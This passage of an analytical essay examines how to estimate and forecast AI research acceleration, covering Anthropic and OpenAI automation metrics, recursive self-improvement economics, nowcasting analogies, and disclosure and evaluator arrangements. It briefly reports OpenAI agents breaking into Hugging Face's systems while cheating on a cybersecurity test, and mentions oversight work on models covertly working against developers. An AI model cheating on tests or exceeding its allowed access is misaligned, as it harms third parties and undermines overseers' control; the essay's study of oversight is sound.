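That fits Anthropic's own statements. In April 2026, the company said the speed-up was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace of progress and came mostly in engineering rather than research judgement. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), it said research was significantly faster than it would be without AI, but still less than twice as fast. Staff who answered an internal poll in March had estimated their own gain at about fourfold, which Greenblatt's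 formula would convert to a 2.1-fold overall speed-up. Either the staff overestimated their gains, or the formula gives too much weight to labour.

Anthropic has not published the method behind its statement about a doubling, so outsiders cannot check it. METR, which reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a small staff survey as a negative one. METR also objected that the company had looked for full automation of research and overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before then.

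### Claude's 26% and OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, AI working with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

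The Chinese technology news site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its own work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then researched how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overrate its own part in the work, the separate copy probably does too. A scale with steps can also exaggerate change, since many tasks may have moved from just below AL4 to just above it.

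Even with perfect ratings, the index would not determine the speed-up, because the same 26% of work led by Claude is compatible with different speed-ups. If the percentages are shares of working time and AI makes the work Claude leads ten times faster, research goes 1.3 times faster when nothing else changes. If the 64% of work at AL3 also goes twice as fast, research goes 2.2 times faster.

OpenAI announced that month, in its post *Research acceleration*, that it had achieved an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. According to the post, OpenAI's agents succeed on only about a third of tasks of four to eight hours, so the system sometimes does what the label describes. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, highlights a chart in the post of how OpenAI's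 researchers have taken up coding agents, but the chart also measures use, not speed.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

A speed-up can feed on itself, because better models help find better methods, which produce better models. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would keep AI progress accelerating even if developers stopped adding people and chips. They call that self-sustaining acceleration, and it requires that

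return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of better methods > 1

The return to research compares how fast methods improve with how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both grow about threefold a year, so the return is 1. At that return, research effort must double each time methods double in efficiency to keep up the pace. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that each 2.7-fold increase in effective compute raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by 6.5 points, or about 4.5 points per doubling. For those 4.5 points to double research effort, each point must increase it by roughly 15%.

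They estimate that the actual figure is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI. If AI has since brought the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point added 9%, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. A doubling of methods would then multiply research effort by only about 1.5, so each round of improvement would be weaker than the last.

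Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough, and different inputs can reverse its result. The staff's estimate is probably too high. If the true gain is Kwa's 1.77 times, each point added only 3.6%. But an average over 16 points hides any recent rise in the gain per point. Kwa notes that Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have added 19%, above the threshold.

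The threshold depends on how fast methods improve. If they improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guesses, instead of threefold, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so an estimate of 9% would exceed it. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, possibly much less, so outsiders can't tell whether it is now large.

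The acceleration could also begin and then stop. AI may help mainly with work that a computer can check, such as making a program run faster on a chip. If that program already runs at half the chip's top speed, it can become at most twice as fast. Once those gains ran out, progress would depend on the parts of research that AI does not speed up.

Ramez Naam also doubts that such an acceleration is under way. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% reliability only on research tasks of about 16 minutes, which suggests that people still do, or at least check, most of the longer work.

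Dario Amodei, by contrast, wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's authors, observes that some people use it for any feedback from models to their own improvement, and others only for fully autonomous or ever-faster growth. Anthropic's own report in June used it for an AI system that designs its successor with no human help, and said this had not happened. Amodei's claim is therefore easiest to defend in the looser sense. Cunningham and colleagues would accept it in that sense, since they think the feedback exists and is getting stronger. The two METR authors do not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

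### What evidence would separate them

A faster rise in benchmark scores would not settle whether AI is speeding up AI research, because growth in computing power could also cause it. Kwa estimates that computing power is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. To separate this effect from AI's contribution, Cunningham and colleagues want developers to publish the training compute of their models since 2024. They also want to know how research spending is split among staff, experiments and the computing that agents use. They found no public data on the agents' share.

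*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), similarly concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure the automation of AI research, and that this evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much additional capability raises productivity. It could compare two AI models instead of AI with no AI, which should avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's second trial. Models one index point apart would be too similar, because the two views predict gains of 9% and 15%, and METR's interval for its new developers was 24 percentage points wide even with several hundred tasks. With models eight points apart, the predictions are about twofold and threefold, and a trial of that size could probably tell them apart. The teams would have to do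 real research for long enough to produce results that others could judge, or the trial would measure coding speed again.

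## Combining the evidence, and how an error about the present carries into a forecast

Nobody has yet run a trial that would measure the research speed-up, so forecasters combine a trend, some public scores and whatever developers disclose, usually by judgement. The formula that merged a forecast temperature with a thermometer reading can also combine the evidence for one entry in the table of the present state of AI, which is the score of the best existing model, released or not, on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

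### A worked estimate for December 2026

This example is only an illustration. It starts from real figures, but the sizes of the errors are assumptions and the disclosure is invented.

The background comes from the trend. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, scored 166. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so three months add 3.5 points. Anthropic's Model 2 led Mythos 5 by 1.5 points, and adding that as an allowance for unreleased models gives a background of 171.

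Three errors affect this figure. The first is in Astra's score, which is probably about as uncertain as Claude Fable 5's. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 is 159.3 to 165.8, which implies a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 2 points. The second is in the allowance for unreleased models, which could easily be off by 2.2 points. The third is in the growth rate, which an earlier Epoch AI analysis put at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. Over three months, that uncertainty adds only about 0.4 points. The variances sum to 4 + 4.84 + 0.16 = 9, so the background's standard deviation is 3 points.

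Now suppose a leading developer discloses that its best internal model scores 168. This observation deserves a larger error than one of Epoch AI's own scores, because the developer calculates the index itself and a rival may have something better. Developers' versions do differ. OpenAI's shows frontier models gaining 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). With a standard deviation of 4 for the disclosure, the formula gives

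K = 9 / (9 + 16) = 0.36

a = 171 + 0.36 × (168 − 171) = 169.9

A = (1 − 0.36) × 9 = 5.76

The standard deviation of the new estimate is 2.4 points, or about two months of progress at 14 points a year.

The disclosure helped only a little, because the background alone had an error of about 2.6 months. The benefit also fades. If unpredictable progress adds a variance of 1 each month, the total variance is back to 9 after a little over three months, so a forecaster who hears from developers twice a year relies mostly on the trend.

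A single score also hides differences between skills. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. A more careful table would have an entry for each skill, as in the example of the two towns with one thermometer. If both entries have a variance of 9 and a covariance of 6, a disclosure about mathematics with the same error as before has a gain of 0.36 for mathematics and 0.24 for software. A mathematics score five points above expectation would raise the software estimate by 1.2 points. If the developer had trained that model specially for mathematics, that increase would be a mistake.

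### When developers choose what to disclose

The formula assumes that errors average to zero, which is unlikely if developers decide which results to publish. Suppose the best existing model scores 174, but outsiders receive five disclosures that average 168 because companies discuss only the models they are about to sell, not the next ones.

A forecaster who treats the five disclosures as independent gives their average a variance of 16/5 = 3.2. The gain rises to 0.74, the estimate falls to 168.8, and its standard deviation is 1.5. The true value is more than three standard deviations above the estimate, compared with 1.7 after a single disclosure, and the forecaster would put the chance of a score that high below one in a thousand. The extra data made the estimate less accurate but reduced its standard deviation, as happened with the ten thermometers hanging in the sun.

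The remedy is an observation operator for disclosures, a rule for what score a developer would probably publish given the best model's score. If disclosed scores usually run four points behind the best model, we should expect a reading of 167 when the state is 171, so an actual reading of 168 should push the estimate up. The operator should also include an error shared by all five disclosures, since they lag for similar reasons. If the shared error has a standard deviation of 3, the estimate becomes 171.4 with a standard deviation of 2.3, which puts the true value of 174 well within the plausible range.

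Weather centres can check a new satellite instrument against older ones, but outsiders cannot check the four-point offset without the scores that companies withhold. Later reports occasionally give them some evidence. The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that METR described in November: Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, in August or September; and Model 4, in September or October.

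A developer's silence can also be evidence that it has a hidden model. Suppose a developer has a model far ahead of its public ones half the time, and that it says nothing in 80% of the cases when it has one and 40% of the cases when it doesn't. The second figure is lower because a developer with no hidden model often wants people to know that. A forecaster who hears nothing should raise their estimate of the chance of a hidden model from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%.

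Selection can distort the growth rate as well as the starting point. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Including the latest of them raised the estimated speed-up in Anthropic's progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

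Outsiders know about those models from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic controlled what METR could publish. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that could speed up other developers. The redactions don't bias the published evidence in an obvious direction, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. But they remove evidence about what makes progress faster, which forecasters need most.

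### How economists estimate GDP before it is known

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a period, is a closer parallel to the state of AI than the weather is. People define it by convention, no law of physics governs it, and the figures arrive late. In the United States, the Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its first estimate about a month after each quarter ends. It publishes two more at monthly intervals, then revises the figures every year, and more thoroughly about every five years.

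Central banks want to know the current quarter's growth before the official figure is published, so economists estimate it from data already available, which is called nowcasting. One common method assumes that a few hidden factors drive many monthly series, such as employment, retail sales and factory output. A Kalman filter estimates the factors and can handle series that are published on different days. Each release changes the nowcast by the difference between the published value and the model's forecast, multiplied by the weight on that series. If the model forecast a 0.2% rise in factory output, the published rise is 0.6%, and the weight is 0.25, the nowcast rises by 0.1 percentage points.

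The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's GDPNow instead forecasts the components of GDP, such as consumption, investment and trade, and adds them up much as the government's statisticians do. Its final nowcast for each quarter has missed the first official figure for annualized growth by roughly 0.8 percentage points on average. That is a large error for an economy that usually grows by 2% or 3% a year.

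The official figure is also revised. The second estimate typically differs from the first by about half a percentage point, and the latest available figure differs from the first by more than a point. The largest errors tend to come at turning points in the economy. For the last quarter of 2008, the first estimate was a fall at an annual rate of 3.8%. A month later the estimate was 6.2%, and later revisions raised it to more than 8%.

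A nowcast can also go wrong because of its observation operator. In early 2025, importers rushed gold into the United States ahead of possible tariffs. GDPNow subtracted these imports like any others, although official statisticians leave most investment gold out of GDP. The standard version's final estimate of GDP growth was −2.7% and that of a version adjusted for gold was −1.5%, while the first official estimate was −0.3%. Similarly, a benchmark score can rise because of something that isn't part of the ability it is supposed to measure.

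### Where the comparisons hold and fail

Weather services, economic nowcasters and AI forecasters all correct an expectation with partial, late data, and must decide how much to trust each source. The arithmetic of the gain is the same for all three, but AI forecasters have no equivalent of the information that weather services and economists use to set the weights.

Meteorologists have equations for calculating how the atmosphere will change from its current state, and economists at least have identities, such as the rule that spending on final goods and services, net of imports, adds up to GDP. AI forecasters have nothing as firm. Their closest equivalent is the rule that effective compute equals the amount of hardware times the efficiency of the methods, which may fail if some methods work better at larger scale.

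Economists can also score their nowcasts every quarter against an agreed figure, even though that figure is later revised. For AI, estimates of past capability can change even within a single index. In Epoch AI's analysis of models up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0. In its 2026 table, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.1, GPT-5.2 scores 153.3, and GPT-5.2 Pro, which the earlier analysis did not include, scores 155.1. The best score at the end of 2025 has therefore risen by about a point, or a month of progress. Epoch AI fixes only two scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the others can change.

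These revisions are modest. Disagreement about which measure should count as the true one is a larger problem. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, though two of them were the highest scorers on ECI. Economists argue about what GDP leaves out, but they still forecast the same published number. If a developer never releases a model, there may also be no later figure for it.

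The data on AI also come from fewer independent sources than the data behind GDP. Official statisticians survey thousands of businesses, so a mistake by one hardly matters, and a shop reporting its monthly sales has little reason to care how its figures affect GDP. A handful of developers hold nearly all the information about the AI frontier, and each knows how a disclosure will affect its customers, rivals and regulators.

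### When AI could do a month's work

An error about the present may or may not matter to a forecast, and time horizons are a convenient way to find out. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will have an even chance on a task that takes a person 167 hours, a working month. If the horizon is h, the target length is L and the horizon doubles every D months, the wait is

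T = D × log₂(L/h)

Going from 16 hours to 167 takes 3.4 doublings. With a doubling time of 4 months, that takes 13.5 months, until about the end of April 2027. With 7 months, it takes 23.7 months, until about March 2028.

Shlegeris guesses that the release lag is 2.5 months, which matters little beside that difference of ten months. On either trend, it would make the date inside a company 2.5 months earlier. Even that may be too much, because METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview before its announcement, so the starting point already includes some of the lag.

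The uncertainty of the measurement itself matters far more. METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, which is 2.7 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at the faster rate. The wait for a month-long task is 17.2 months starting from 8.5 hours and 6.4 months starting from 55 hours.

An error in the starting horizon shifts every date by the same number of months, however distant the target. An error in the growth rate grows with each doubling that remains. These are the waits from 16 hours, in months:

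| Length of task | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours (two weeks) | 9.3 | 16.3 | 7.0 |
| 167 hours (a month) | 13.5 | 23.7 | 10.2 |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 27.9 | 48.8 | 20.9 |

For two-week tasks, the 11 months of uncertainty from METR's interval matter more than the choice of trend. For month-long tasks, the two matter about equally, and for year-long tasks, the choice of trend matters about twice as much.

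This comparison isn't quite fair because it sets a full 95% interval against a choice between two trends, so it is better to compare typical errors. The interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. If the forecaster's doubling time is 5 months with a standard deviation of 1 month, the starting point and the growth rate each contribute about 3.4 months of error to the date for month-long tasks. For year-long tasks they contribute 3.4 and 7 months respectively, which is the same pattern as before.

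If no new measurement arrives, an error in the growth rate also becomes an error in the estimate of the present. By the end of November 2026, about eight and a half months after METR's evaluation, a forecaster using the 4-month trend would estimate the best horizon at 70 hours, and one using the 7-month trend would estimate it at 37. Another measurement as imprecise as the one for Mythos Preview could not show which was right.

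The choice of tasks can matter more than any of this. OpenAI's success rates on its own research tasks implied a horizon of about 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. At that rate, the horizon would reach a month 31 months later, in May 2029, about two years after the earliest date above.

It is also unclear whether a month-long task is just a longer version of a day-long one. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that counting the horses mentioned in *Anna Karenina* might take one person ten hours, but 300 people with a page each could finish in a minute. METR picks tasks that people cannot easily divide, but most projects that take months do divide into parts. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could plan a large project and others carry out the pieces, and the horizon might rise much faster than any past trend. Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing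 a six-month project well enough might itself take two months.

### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Cotra's January forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence shows the sizes of these errors. She predicted a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. She later checked her own reasoning.

Cotra started from Claude Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon and treated it as the level at the beginning of January, but the model had come out 38 days earlier, on 24 November. At the long-run doubling time of 212 days, the horizon would grow 13% in that time. She also rounded the trend to two doublings a year, which raised her forecast from about 16 hours to 20 and more than cancelled the dating error. She then added a little for signs of faster recent progress.

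These are the forecasts for the end of 2026 that start from five hours on each date, in hours:

| Trend | Start on 1 January | Start on 24 November |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, doubling every 212 days | 16 | 19 |
| Since 2024, doubling every 118 days | 43 | 53 |
| 2025 alone, doubling every 3.5 months | 54 | 69 |

The choice of trend changes the forecast more than threefold. Misdating the start lowers the forecast by 13% on the slowest trend and about 28% on the fastest, since a given delay misses more progress when progress is quicker. Cotra concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the latest year than from the last seven.

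Opus 4.6's measured horizon in February was about 12 hours, longer than the 6 to 8 hours the three trends had predicted. But the measurement's interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it should have moved a careful estimate only slightly. If a forecaster expects the fastest trend's prediction of 8 hours to be off by a typical factor of 1.4, the formula, applied to logarithms of the horizons, gives the measurement a gain of 0.22 and raises the estimate to about 9 hours.

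Cotra changed her forecast much more than that, to over 100 hours by the end of the year. Starting from 12 hours in February, the slowest trend gives 35 hours and the fastest about 100, so most of her revision was a change of mind about the growth rate. She also took into account that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and that other agents had written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

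The same January post predicted that the best ECI score would rise from 154 in November 2025 to 169 by the end of 2026, at 15.5 points a year. Astra scored 166 in early September, which is on that line. Cotra had roughly the same knowledge of the present in both cases, but ECI had risen at a steady rate since 2024, while the record of time horizons supported several growth rates.

People still disagree about which growth rate to use for time horizons. *METR Time Horizons* calculates growth of about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts, will become harder to scale up. A developer that spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount tenfold while adding only 9% to the total. Once reinforcement learning takes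 up half the compute, the same increase would require five and a half times the total. Naam thinks progress on real work is already far slower than the trends imply, at least at 80% reliability.

### If progress feeds on itself

Small errors about the present matter so much in weather forecasting because the atmosphere amplifies them. Under steady exponential growth, the percentage error stays constant, so an estimate of the present that is 20% too low makes every later estimate 20% too low as well.

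That changes if better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose capability, on some scale, doubles in eight months, then in four, then in two. An outsider who sees only what existed 2.5 months ago starts with an estimate 16% below the true level. After a year, the true level is 10.7 and the outsider's forecast is 4, which is 63% too low. The outsider's forecast of when AI will reach a given level is still only 2.5 months late. The release lag therefore causes only a small error in forecasting when AI will reach some level, but a large one in forecasting how capable it will be on a given day.

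A small error about the research speed-up could matter even more, because it may change whether the forecast shows progress accelerating at all. Suppose each round of improvement produces r times as much as the previous one. Over twenty rounds, the total is about 5 times the first round if r is 0.8, 9 if r is 0.9, 20 if r is 1 and 57 if r is 1.1. If an estimate of 0.9 had a typical error of 0.1, we could not tell from it whether the process fades or keeps going. Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures put the feedback below 1, but other reasonable inputs put it above.

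Even well-informed people have recently misjudged how fast progress is. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. If METR's figure of 1.9 is right and the old rate was 15.5 points a year, a forecast that assumed a speed-up of 1.2 would be about 5 points too low after six months, or four months of progress at the old rate.

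According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it attributed most of it to AI. Staff using the most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice their estimate with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Self-reports like these have been too high before. METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration. Whether progress fades or accelerates may depend on such bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them, so outsiders cannot check METR's finding.

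## Disclosure rules and outside evaluators as sources of data

Weather centres know what each instrument measures, how often it reports, how late its readings arrive and how large its errors tend to be. Someone forecasting AI can ask the same about every channel through which information leaves an AI company. Because companies write or edit most of this information themselves, it also matters who sees it and who checks it.

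### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports under a voluntary policy. The version in force since 8 July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), commits the company to a report every three to six months, and each must describe the company as it stood at most 30 days before publication. The August report covered the period up to 15 July, 30 days before it was published.

If a report appears every three months, the newest one describes the company as it was one to four months ago, or two and a half months ago on average. If reports appear every six months, the average is four months. At 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scores rise 5 points in four months. At about 29 points a year, the rate that METR's estimate implies for Anthropic's own version of the index, they rise almost 10.

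The policy requires a report to cover every public model. A report must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks, from misalignment or automated research, well above those of models in earlier reports. A model that is only slightly better than its predecessors, like Model 2, could fall outside this rule, though Anthropic may include it voluntarily. If Anthropic decides between reports that an internal model poses such risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that decision, regardless of when it started using the model.

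The reports also rate risk, which is a coarse measure of ability. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the policy, rated the risk from automated research "very low" and judged Claude Opus 4.6 far from able to fully automate such research. A model could improve for many months without changing that rating. The August report's index and CoBench scores were more useful to forecasters, but the policy does not specify which tests a report must include, so later reports may not repeat them.

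Anthropic may redact a report to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or to comply with the law. It has to disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees see the full text. The policy requires an outside review if a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research and the redactions keep readers from judging whether they agree with the report's conclusions. It also requires a review, public or private, whenever the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust is a governance body that also approves the choice of reviewers.

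### METR's review of the February report

METR reviewed the February section on automated research, using non-public material that Anthropic supplied for the review and some that METR had seen in an earlier one. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had seen only the evidence presented. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

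The review served as a calibration by giving readers a reason to assign a larger error to the company's later statements about automation, even though the one it examined was probably right. METR also recommended larger staff surveys with more finely graded answers, and other data that would show progress earlier.

Unless the trust asks for a review, whether one is compulsory depends on whether Anthropic judges that it has crossed its own threshold. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to progress twice as fast as before, if AI's contribution to research plausibly explains much of the increase. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubled progress means about 81-fold growth. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If the company agrees, it will have to get an outside review of any heavily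 redacted report that covers a model past the threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in November that the company would publish its own analysis of whether it has crossed it.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence for Cotra's view comes from METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked there from 12 August to 29 October and published on 5 November, so its evidence was more recent than any Risk Report's. METR saw data on training, compute and unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

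METR estimates that the rate of progress on well-defined tasks roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lorica notes that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If the old rate was 15.5 points a year, multiples of 1.1, 1.4 and 2.9 give 17, 22 and 45 points a year, so even a team with deep access could not determine the growth rate precisely.

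The newest unreleased models changed the estimate only slightly, so METR's access to compute data was probably more valuable. The data let METR rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration, which outsiders cannot do from test scores alone. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to take much of this on trust, though METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces McCandlish's defence of the redactions. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. METR is not confident in its finding about bottlenecks. According to Infobae,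 it changed its understanding of them several times during the work.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside a company for weeks or months. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for using them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo argues that no test of a final version could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development.

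On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. The two companies have since taken different approaches.

Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, and may ask them to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the assessment that METR published in November, which McCandlish describes as separate from this programme. Outsiders should therefore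 learn more from the embedded team's reports, if Anthropic interprets "model design" narrowly.

Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have such terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs permission to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, which Anthropic pays. The two companies already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

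OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. They cover different subjects:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |
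| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

None of these covers capabilities in general, compute or the research speed-up, so they will probably add little to a table of the present state of AI. They may still be valuable for safety.

The terms also restrict what the assessors can publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will study a few models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Apollo's team of six will stay for four months and, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), can publicly explain the limits on its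 work. One limit, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but says that it falls short of Altman's pledge. He was more encouraged when OpenAI later released data over time on its models'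 perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

Time on site also limits the evidence. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts how two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), the principles for assessors that OpenAI published in September also delay publication by reserving time to fix problems first.

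### What the law requires

Companies can't opt out of disclosure laws as they can voluntary arrangements. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), which describes the rules as of January 2026, reports that the most useful information disclosed through the main legal channels goes to officials, not the public.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential and do not include the underlying test data. Developers must also report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects some employees who report dangers. The documents that the law makes public include each developer's safety framework, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company assesses and reduces risks. These frameworks describe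 how a company would respond to a dangerous model, but they don't disclose whether it has one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version signed in December 2025 requires confidential quarterly summaries and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. Developers must register, so the state knows whom to ask, but they do not have to register their internal models.

In the European Union, developers who follow the code of practice for general-purpose models write a detailed report on each model for officials. The report must describe how the developer uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Kwon and Casper point out that this duty begins when a model goes on the market. For a model used only internally, the main document is a general safety framework, so a developer could use the model for months before officials received a detailed report on it.

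Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. Kwon and Casper find no independent verification in either the California or the New York law. The Illinois audits could provide it, but not in time for an estimate made now.

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in these rules:

- Key terms are vague. The Californian and New York laws apply to models that a developer uses "extensively" inside the company, but do not define the word.
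- The rules assume that a model changes only when the developer releases a new version. An internal model can change continuously, and the two state laws do not say which changes require a new report before the next quarter.
- Officials cannot find out independently which internal models exist. They need information to know what to ask for, and can get that information only by asking.

For comparison, inspectors work on site at American nuclear plants and have live monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial plans before testing.

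Some information reaches the public when officials act on it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such enforcement happens after something has gone wrong, so it gives a forecaster reports of incidents but no regular measurements.

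### A proposal for what to disclose

The laws leave developers to decide what a summary should contain. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, propose a list. They include any model that does important work inside the developer, such as research or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. Their list has four categories, with examples of what a developer would report in each:

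| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research; how internal models differ from public ones; the share of internal computing that goes to running them |
| Usage | The tasks they do; how long they work without human direction; what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews |
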